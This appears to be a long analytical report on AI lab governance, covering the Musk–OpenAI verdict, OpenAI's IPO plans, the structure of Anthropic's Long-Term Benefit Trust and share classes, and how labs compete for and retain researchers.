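The trial in Oakland, California, lasted about three weeks. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims (Michigan Public, 2026).

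The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also did not decide the claim against Microsoft or one of OpenAI's defenses, that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and pledged to appeal, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts are reluctant to reopen questions of fact, such as whether he missed the deadline, and the judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026).

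The attorneys general are still best placed to challenge OpenAI over its purpose. Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization on condition that the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and omitted nothing material, so he could revisit the matter if that proved untrue.

### The plan to sell shares to the public

The verdict removed a major obstacle to a stock market listing. Three weeks later, on June 8, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). It had not chosen a date and said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out while it was private.

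Employees have since heard several forecasts of when OpenAI will go public. In June, Altman told them to expect a listing "within the next year" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*, 2026). In August, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out 2026. By December, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, and Brockman called 2027 "most likely" in an interview (Lichtenberg, *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*, 2026).

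OpenAI is meanwhile trying to raise money privately. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by December it had reduced this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, EconoTimes reports. Even the lower valuation would be well above the spring's $852 billion, giving employees who already held shares a large gain on paper. But they cannot sell freely until OpenAI lists, while Google and Meta can offer recruits publicly traded shares.

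The foundation could keep control of the company after a listing. It would keep its power to appoint directors for as long as it held the Class N shares, and the company could not weaken the shares' rights without the foundation's written approval. But the foundation's board can choose to give the shares up. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that these shares and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. If new investors asked for weaker terms, the foundation's board would decide, and nine of its eleven directors also run the company that needs the investors' money.

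## Anthropic's trust, founder share and employee votes

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, when a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI's capped-profit company. Their own lab has no nonprofit parent and no cap on profits. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). A trust elects most of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave the founders a majority of the general shareholder vote and employees a vote on a few matters.

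### Why PBC status was not enough

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the founders thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, which requires investors' money. A public benefit corporation can sell shares from its first day, whereas OpenAI started as a nonprofit and had to create a subsidiary to raise money from investors.

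The founders also expected AI to affect many people who have no contract with the company, which economists call externalities. A customer who dislikes a model can stop paying for it, but the victim of a cyberattack that the model made easier may never have dealt with Anthropic. Governments usually limit harmful externalities by law, but Anthropic argued when it announced the trust in 2023 that the law had not yet adapted to AI.

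PBC status lets directors weigh these effects, but they still answer only to stockholders and often receive part of their pay in stock. Anthropic decided its directors should answer to someone else as well, so it created what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

### The trust's original design

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) grew out of a committee that Anthropic wrote into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic redesigned it with outside lawyers, who also looked for ways to get around it.

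The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the trustees hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT has the same aim as Anthropic, and its trustees must ensure that the company balances stockholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects and its public benefit.

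The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which at first let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It would elect two and then three as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic said it delayed the majority because young companies work best with few people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct problems with what was an experiment. In the same funding round, it gave investors a board seat of their own.

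The trustees influence Anthropic mainly through the directors they choose. Unlike the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, they cannot halt the release of a model. But the company must warn them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). They can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. Morley and colleagues write that the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when a request would take clearly unreasonable effort.

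Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Since then, the trustees have chosen new members themselves, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

### A majority with an empty seat

The board has since grown to seven seats. In February 2026, the trust gained the right to elect four of them, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The business ethics professor Kingston noted Anthropic's April 14 announcement that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, had given the trust's directors a majority. The majority came well before the deadline. But Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October.

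With that seat empty, the trust had elected three of the six directors and other shareholders had elected the other three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, for example over a model release, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust was entitled to fill a majority of the seats and could have chosen a fourth director at any time, but it left the seat empty for about five months.

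### Five classes of shares

Anthropic (2026) sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The sale raised about $81 billion and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Its prospectus for investors describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
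| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of votes on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

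A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share. Anthropic cannot dilute the share by issuing more stock. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share is voted in line with how the Class A votes split, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together these make up about 9% of the company and perhaps a seventh of all Class A shares, so the founders control around 57% of the general vote in total. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Doing so would reduce their wealth but would not change the 50.1%.

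Anthropic's largest partners, Amazon and Google, hold Class N shares, which carry no general votes. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%. A Class N share normally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds another 6.5% of the stock as Class N shares, according to Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*.

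### If public shareholders want faster growth

Suppose growth slows and investors want Anthropic to release models sooner. They propose a candidate for one of the three seats that shareholders elect, who wins 80% of the Class A votes. This is only about 40% of the general vote, so the founders outvote them with their single share. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

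The investors could win the seat if the founders were deadlocked, because the founders' share would then follow the Class A vote. A deadlock is unlikely, since the founders have worked together for years. Even if the investors won all three seats, the trust's four directors could outvote the investors' directors.

Investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in stock. That matters less in the near future, because Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale alongside it, more than the roughly $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its longer-term commitments are roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and it will need either fast-growing revenue or more investors to pay for them.

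Some of the pressure comes from contracts. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft bought Class N shares in the private sale, and all five sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights their shares do not, including a say over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. No supplier is known to have used these rights to influence decisions about safety. But a lab that had to pay for computing power it ordered years earlier would find it hard to slow down, whoever controlled its board.

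### If the trust wants a new chief executive

The trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, because the board appoints the person in that role. The trustees would have to persuade their four directors to remove him. If the other three directors opposed the removal, it would pass 4 to 3. The trustees could replace any of their own directors who refused and have the board vote again.

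This plan has two weak points. According to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats also needs approval from outside the trust. If that approval were refused, the trust could count on only three of the seven directors. A vacancy would have a similar effect, because a 3–3 tie would leave Amodei in his job unless his conflict of interest forced him to abstain.

Amodei could stay on the board even if he lost his job as chief executive, because he holds one of the seats filled by the general shareholder vote, which the founders control. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board and holds another of those seats. The new chief executive would then report to a board that included Amodei and probably two of his allies.

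OpenAI's directors also had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they reinstated him because the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat. Google owns a large part of Anthropic and has its own frontier lab, so it might offer them jobs, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff. Microsoft estimated in 2023 what hiring OpenAI's staff would cost, and the same share of Anthropic's value would be around $435 billion, so Google would more likely hire only a few dozen people. Anthropic's employees can also use their votes against the trust, an option OpenAI's staff lacked.

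### If founders and employees want to overrule the trust

In 2023, Anthropic described three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this route a "failsafe", and the supermajority it required grew as the trust gained power.

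The founders now have a larger role in this. Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 prospectus as allowing founders and employees to overrule the trust, but only together. If he is right, the "limited matters" on which Class E shares vote probably include changes to the trust.

Suppose the trust's directors refuse to release a new model, and the founders, who think the directors are wrong, ask employees to help them curb the trust. If the change required half of 1,000 employee votes, the founders would need 500 people to agree. If it required 85%, 151 employees could block it.

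A high threshold protects the trust only when employees are divided. The 97% of OpenAI's employees who signed the letter against their board would have met almost any threshold. A secret ballot at Anthropic would leave more room for dissent than a public letter, but if employees shared the founders' view of a dispute, they could still vote together in numbers high enough to meet it.

Because the trustees would know this before they acted, they would have good reason to explain a controversial decision to the staff, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. They might also avoid any decision that most employees would oppose, even one the trustees thought was right.

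### What changes when founders leave

The founders' share lapses after fewer than three of the seven founders have been members of the company that holds it for 90 days. Until then, control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. If a majority of members can direct the share, then once only three founders are left, two of them could control 50.1% of the general vote.

After that, the founders' voting power passes to the ordinary shareholders. Someone with 2% of the Class A votes has about 1% of the general vote today and would then have 2%. Investors would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four, because its share does not expire.

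Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. It would face investors instead of founders, and the investors would have more reason to press for profit. They might also be able to weaken the trust if they took over the founders' role in overruling it. The choice of trustees would matter more then than it does now, when the founders can restrain both the trust and the investors.

### The dispute over investors' power

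Critics worried about investors long before the listing. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. Amazon and Google might have been able to do so with a few other investors, depending on the size of the supermajority required and which shares counted.

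Anthropic answered that few people get such a structure right on the first attempt, so it needed a way to fix mistakes. Some legal scholars would defend the investors' power more strongly. When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that uses this case to argue that such directors can hurt investors and defeat the mission. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, so by this reasoning the investors' power was a useful check on them.

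The new share classes remove most of the danger that AI Lab Watch identified. Amazon and Google have no general votes, and no group of outside investors can win a vote without the founders. The complaint about secrecy still applied in October 2026, when loops could find no rule in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the rule must be in the unpublished trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have bound the trust to choose certain directors. Recruits who joined Anthropic because of the trust could not read the override rule, the main exception to the trust's power.

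### Are the trustees the right people?

According to the prospectus, the trust should consist of people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its four members at the time of the listing were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Unlike Christiano, none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

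The directors the trust has elected have similar strengths. Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell have all held senior positions at very large companies. They are well qualified to judge a budget or a chief executive, but they would depend on others to judge whether a model might deceive its testers.

Anthropic can reply that the trustees' job is to choose directors, and that it never expected them to intervene in daily decisions. Judging people well may be the more important skill for that job. Bernanke also has more experience than almost any AI researcher of making decisions under pressure that affect the whole economy. The weakness would matter in a dispute over technical evidence. If Anthropic's managers considered a model safe and some of its researchers disagreed, the trustees would have to decide whom to believe. They can ask the company for resources, which might include independent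 technical advisers. One seat on the trust was also still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

### A public benefit that nobody can measure

Anthropic's legal purpose commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's benefit. Reasonable people could cite that purpose to defend either releasing a powerful model or withholding it. The trust has the same purpose, so it does little to resolve this disagreement. A trustee who thinks the directors have weighed these aims wrongly can offer a different judgement but has no measure to test the directors' decision against.

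The vagueness also makes the purpose hard to enforce. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the trust. They mention no such right for the public. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general.

Anthropic's listing made it easier to sue its directors over how they balance profit and purpose, because it lowered the shareholding required to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at $83 each. Some employees probably own that many, but the legal test is still lenient toward the directors.

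Anthropic created the trust to address the weakness of PBC status. In its prospectus, it warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of Class A shares. The warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to making any such decision. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus as a whole played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

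### The case for and against founder control

The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* that Anthropic asked its shareholders in September 2026 to approve special voting rights for its founders. Without those rights, the founders' stake would have given them only limited voting power after the listing. Such arrangements are now common, and about 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites.

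Anthropic justifies the special share by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In a letter to investors, the founders kept the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if that put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Without the special share, ordinary shareholders could have replaced Dario and Daniela Amodei on the board with people who wanted to go faster, although the trust's four directors would still have held a majority. The founders' pledge to give away most of their shares may also make them less tempted by profit. If the share price fell by 10%, each founder's holding would lose about $2 billion, roughly $400 million of which they meant to keep.

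The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which reprints a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic divides power among seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrates it in Musk. But the seven have stayed united since they left OpenAI, which helps them run the company and also makes them less likely to check one another.

The same report gives Meta as an example of what can go wrong when founders ignore their shareholders. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who wanted more caution. Anthropic's structure shuts out safety-minded investors as thoroughly as those who want faster growth.

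Vonk concludes that governments are the only outside oversight left. This goes a little too far, because the trustees are outsiders and elect most of the board. But the trust is much better protected against investors than against the founders, who can overrule it if they have the employees' support. If the founders began to put growth ahead of safety, the outcome could depend on how employees voted.

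### What the employees' vote protects

On Mowshowitz's reading, the employees' vote matters when the founders want to overrule the trust, because employees can then agree or refuse. The vote gives them no say over whether to release a model or how much computing power safety researchers receive. If the founders and the trust agreed on something most researchers thought was reckless, Class E shares would not help the researchers stop it.

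Employees could protect the mission by refusing to support a founder who wanted to weaken the trust. They work more closely with the models than the trustees do, many of them chose Anthropic for its approach to safety, and the founders cannot easily replace them all before a vote. The founder would have to convince employees, who are best able to judge whether the reason for the change was good.

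Those people also own ordinary shares. Suppose a researcher values the mission at $600,000 a year, as in the earlier examples, and has $5 million in Anthropic stock. The trust's directors delay a model for a year for safety reasons, and the share price falls by 10%. The researcher loses $500,000 and might still support the trust. A colleague with the same beliefs and $20 million in stock loses $2 million and has a strong reason to side with the founders. Holders of Class E shares therefore have a financial interest that the trustees lack, even though the Class E shares themselves carry no claim on profits.

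The vote therefore protects employees' shares more reliably than it protects the mission. Employees can use it to resist a decision by the trust that would cost the company money. But if the founders want to remove the trust in order to earn more, employees have to vote against their own financial interests to stop them, which they might do, though having a vote gives them no extra reason to.

Giving employees a vote is still better for the mission than letting the founders alone overrule the trust, and probably better than the earlier arrangement, which let a large enough group of investors do so. Amazon and Google bought their stakes as businesses, while at least some employees gave up higher pay elsewhere to work on safety. How well employees protect the mission will depend on whom Anthropic hires from now on, and on how many of those people would have joined without the shares.

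## How rivals controlled by founders or parent companies compete for researchers

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no trust or foundation that chooses directors to protect a mission. Their founders or parent companies can change a lab's aims without outside approval. If researchers cared a lot about legal protection for a mission, these labs should struggle to hire and keep them, even with more money to spend. Google DeepMind has been losing many more people than it used to, but it is unclear how much of this has to do with mission.

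### Who controls the comparison labs

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years asking for more independence. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, and one of their ideas was a legal structure used by nonprofits. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Because the founders had already sold the company, they had little leverage beyond their willingness to leave.

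Google has since integrated DeepMind more closely. In 2023, it merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI team. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the technology chief, and became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and does not have the title of chief executive, according to Fortune (2026).

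Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but has about three-fifths of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Shareholders who object to what he spends on researchers cannot outvote him.

The Future of Life Institute notes that Nevada requires benefit corporations to report annually on their public benefit. xAI no longer had to do so after it gave up its benefit-corporation status in 2024. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's shares were trading publicly by late June.

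Two younger labs rely on investors. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024, and he has said it might not release a product until it finds a fundamental breakthrough in making powerful AI safe. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines, a public benefit corporation, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Neither company is known to have an outside body like Anthropic's trust. Their purposes depend on their founders and on how long investors will wait.

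### Cash, shares, chips and whole start-ups

A listed parent company can pay researchers in shares they can sell as soon as the shares vest. Google and Meta have given AI researchers large grants that vest early, sometimes within months. Kahn (2026) explains in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that Google adopted this tactic to stop Meta from luring its best people away. Like OpenAI's removal of its vesting cliff, early vesting makes an offer more attractive but gives people less reason to stay.

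Start-ups struggle to match these offers. They can give their first employees shares that might one day be worth billions, but they cannot afford large cash packages for many people, and their shares are riskier than Google's or Meta's.

Start-ups are also at a disadvantage in computing power. Google designs its own AI chips, and the other big labs buy so many from Nvidia that they get priority. The disadvantage is smaller than it looks, though, because the big labs also need chips to serve their customers. Suppose a large lab has 100,000 chips and leaves 20% of them for 2,000 researchers, which is 10 chips each. A start-up with 2,000 chips could leave 90% of them for 50 researchers, or 36 each. The start-up's researchers would have more chips on average, but the large lab could run a single experiment on 20,000 chips, ten times the start-up's total. A researcher who wants to try many small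 ideas might therefore prefer the start-up, but it could not train the largest models.

A rich company can also pay a start-up to hire its staff. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from the chatbot company Character.AI, and the deal brought its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, back to Google. The following year, Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to run Meta's new superintelligence lab.

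In such deals, the rival pays the start-up itself, so the team can move together and the company can pass some of the money to its investors. If the rival instead hired the researchers one by one, each would worry about leaving colleagues behind, and the investors would lose what they paid for and might try to stop the hiring. The buyer needs a great deal of cash and a leader who can commit it quickly, and Zuckerberg has both. A nonprofit that depended on donations, like OpenAI in its early years, could not have made such a deal.

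Parent companies can keep ties with people who leave. When Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to found Discovery Loop in August 2026, Google planned to take a stake in the start-up and supply it with cloud computing, according to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026). Apple, by contrast, is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, according to Axios. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective recruits.

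A founder's vision can attract staff even if it has no legal protection. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek, sets no performance targets and gives researchers about half of each day to explore their own ideas. He has called keeping the team together his one core interest. Rivals still hired several of DeepSeek's main developers, and its report on the V4 model marks 10 of nearly 300 authors as having left. Liang said the risk of losing people eased a good deal after DeepSeek raised money from investors, because staff had received a lot of stock options.

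### What Meta offered in 2025 and what it paid

Zuckerberg began recruiting personally after Meta's latest AI model fell short of expectations. Sam Altman soon claimed Meta was offering OpenAI's staff $100 million bonuses. In a leaked meeting, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called Altman's claims "dishonest". Bosworth said Meta had made very large offers to only a small number of senior people, and that these were complex packages rather than cash bonuses. The Decoder (2025) reported that Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, also denied getting a $100 million signing bonus.

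Wired later reported higher figures, saying that Meta had offered up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and had made at least ten such offers to people at OpenAI. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, called such statements false and said people had "misrepresented" the company's pay. Both sides had reasons to choose their figures carefully, since Altman could make Meta's recruits look greedy by exaggerating and Meta did not want every candidate to expect $100 million.

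| Researcher | Reported offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Deitke, co-founder of the start-up Vercept | About $125 million over four years, then up to $250 million | Refused the first offer and accepted the second |
| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder of Thinking Machines | $1.5 billion, a figure Meta calls "inaccurate and ridiculous" | Refused in summer 2025 but joined Meta later that year; terms unknown |
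| Others at Thinking Machines | $200 million to $1 billion | All refused at the time |
| Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai of OpenAI | Rumored bonuses of $100 million | Accepted; Beyer denied the figure |
| Jiahui Yu, Hongyu Ren, Shuchao Bi and Shengjia Zhao of OpenAI | No individual figures published | Accepted |

The offer to Deitke is the best supported. The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times, gives the first figure. International Business Times UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta* repeats the second from the New York Times, which had spoken to two people close to the talks. Bizz Buzz repeats the $1.5 billion figure for Tulloch from the Wall Street Journal. Part of Stone's objection was that the value of any package would depend on Meta's share price.

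These figures are reported offers, not what Meta has paid. Suppose a researcher accepts $200 million in shares that vest evenly over four years and leaves after one year. If the share price has not changed, Meta has paid $50 million. If the price has fallen by 20%, it has paid $40 million. A grant that vests immediately, as some of Meta's reportedly did, would cost it much more. The largest offers are probably a better guide to what Meta was prepared to risk than to what its researchers received.

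Meta approached more than 100 people at OpenAI and hired at least 10, according to the Wall Street Journal. Some of the others never received a firm offer, so they did not all turn Meta down. An OpenAI employee told Wired that the reported sums were "about how much it would take" to move to Meta, and others doubted they would have as much influence there. One critic quoted by Goldman (2025) argued that high pay would not keep people at a company their peers looked down on.

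Meta's offers were large enough to recruit researchers, but some soon left. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI within about a month of joining Meta's superintelligence lab, Wired reported in August 2025.

The refusals are weaker evidence that mission motivates researchers than they appear. Deitke turned down $31 million a year because he wanted to continue with his start-up, Vercept, then accepted up to $62 million a year after meeting Zuckerberg. If money alone changed his mind, staying at Vercept was worth between those two amounts to him. That value would include what he expected his shares to earn, the pleasure of running his own company and any belief in its purpose. The people at Thinking Machines who refused offers also owned shares in a start-up, which investors had just valued at $12 billion.

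### Retention and hiring data

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) calculated the share of each lab's employees who were still there at the end of their second year. It was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure covers employees hired between 2021 and early 2023.

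These retention rates do not follow the labs' legal commitments. DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary corporation, kept its staff about as well as Anthropic did. The gap was two percentage points, which would be four people if Anthropic hired 200 in the period. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company throughout, yet it kept only slightly more of its staff than Meta did.

SignalFire worked from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and often update late. It counted all employees, not only researchers, and could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company. It left out xAI because the lab was too new. The figures predate Meta's summer 2025 offers, when staying at a lab usually meant giving up much less money.

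SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to make the opposite move, and nearly eleven times more likely in the case of DeepMind. The labs' sizes may explain part of this. If DeepMind had four times as many engineers as Anthropic and every engineer was equally likely to switch, four people would join Anthropic from DeepMind for each one who went the other way. SignalFire acknowledged that DeepMind's larger, longer-serving team would produce more departures, but did not say whether it had adjusted for this. Still, size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, especially for OpenAI.

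A newer dataset from the London firm Zeki Data covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It excludes managers, interns and non-technical staff, so it better matches the people labs compete for, though it also relies on public information and may miss some of them. Zeki found that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two. In 2025, Meta made 3 hires per departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

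The ratio of hires to departures depends heavily on growth. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them in a year. One grows by 27%, DeepMind's average rate since 2022, so it hires 370 people, or 3.7 for each departure. The other grows by 152%, Anthropic's average rate, so it hires 1,620 people, or about 16 for each departure. Researchers are equally likely to leave either lab, but the ratio makes the second look more than four times better at keeping them.

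Growth doesn't explain everything, though. OpenAI has grown by about 97% a year. Combining these growth rates with the 2025 ratios suggests that for every 100 researchers each lab had at the start of the year, about 7 left Anthropic and about 21 left OpenAI. This estimate is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but it fits SignalFire's finding that Anthropic kept people better than OpenAI.

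Over the twelve months to August 2026, 25% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta has grown without a legally binding mission. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that two engineers had joined Meta over the previous year for each one who left, the best ratio among the large technology companies.

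### The prominent moves of 2026

Few of the best-known researchers who moved in 2026 gave mission as their reason.

| Researcher | Move | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI co-founder | To Anthropic in May | Expected the next few years at the frontier to be "especially formative"; wanted to return to research |
| Noam Shazeer, co-lead of Google's Gemini models | To OpenAI in June | Looked forward to working with an "exceptional team" |
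| John Jumper, Nobel laureate at Google DeepMind | To Anthropic in June | None |
| Lilian Weng, co-founder of Thinking Machines | To OpenAI in July | Left because of illness and stress; wanted a narrower, more predictable job |
| Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | To his own start-up in August | Found it hard to make fundamental changes in a large company |

Karpathy joined the team that carries out Claude's largest training runs, as Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports, and is building a group that uses Claude to speed up training research. His statement (Quartz, 2026) mentions the frontier but not safety or Anthropic's public purpose. People announcing a new job tend to be polite and brief, so the omission proves little. Shazeer's post, in Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026), was also short.

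Several of these people took colleagues with them. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, followed him to Anthropic. Dean left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Each group may have moved because of one person's decision, so the three departures for Anthropic are not necessarily independent evidence that its mission attracts researchers.

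### Mission, equity, research or the winning side

If mission drove most of these moves, researchers should have gone mainly to labs with strong public commitments, even for lower pay. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic has lost few researchers even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has refused to match the largest offers. But about a fifth of the researchers who left DeepMind went to Meta. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, and Dean may care about that status, but he complained about Google's inertia, not its duty to shareholders.

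The prospect of equity gains explains the timing better. Shazeer joined OpenAI ten days after it announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. International Business Times UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* reported that OpenAI was then aiming to list as early as September. A $10 million grant of OpenAI shares at its spring valuation of $852 billion would have been worth about $14.7 million at the $1.25 trillion valuation it sought in December, ignoring dilution. Alphabet was already one of the world's largest companies, so its shares had less room to grow that fast. Axios reports that some researchers also feel they have to earn money soon because they fear AI will automate much of their work and weaken their bargaining power.

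However, a recruit who arrives just before a listing has missed most of the growth. Someone interested only in large gains might do better at a new start-up, if they could bear the risk. David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which investors soon valued at $5.1 billion. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubts that money was Jumper's main reason for moving. He suspects that Jumper saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, which plans to do more work in biology.

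Research freedom and computing power often draw people to different places, so they should be treated as separate explanations. Computing power draws people to large labs. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 relays a report by The Information that professors left several leading American universities for such labs in 2026 because of the computing power there. Two of them joined Meta's superintelligence lab in July. Joey Gonzalez of the University of California, Berkeley, expected most colleagues on leave at AI labs never to return, because going back to limited equipment would be so hard. But a shortage of computing power cannot explain why so many people have left Google, which makes its own chips, unless Google was giving them too small a share.

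Limits on researchers' freedom better explain the departures from DeepMind. In 2025, the lab tightened its internal review of research papers and began delaying some of them by six months, the Financial Times reported. DeepMind had also moved most of the scientists who wrote the main AlphaFold paper to other projects, and 13 of its 29 authors have left. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

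For those people, research freedom and mission were hard to separate. A biologist who joined DeepMind to solve scientific problems for the public's benefit would have lost both if reassigned to Gemini. This resembles the mission drift in Besley and Ghatak's model, where an employer has to pay more once its staff stop valuing its purpose. Google made special grants to researchers at about the same time, though mainly because of competition from Meta.

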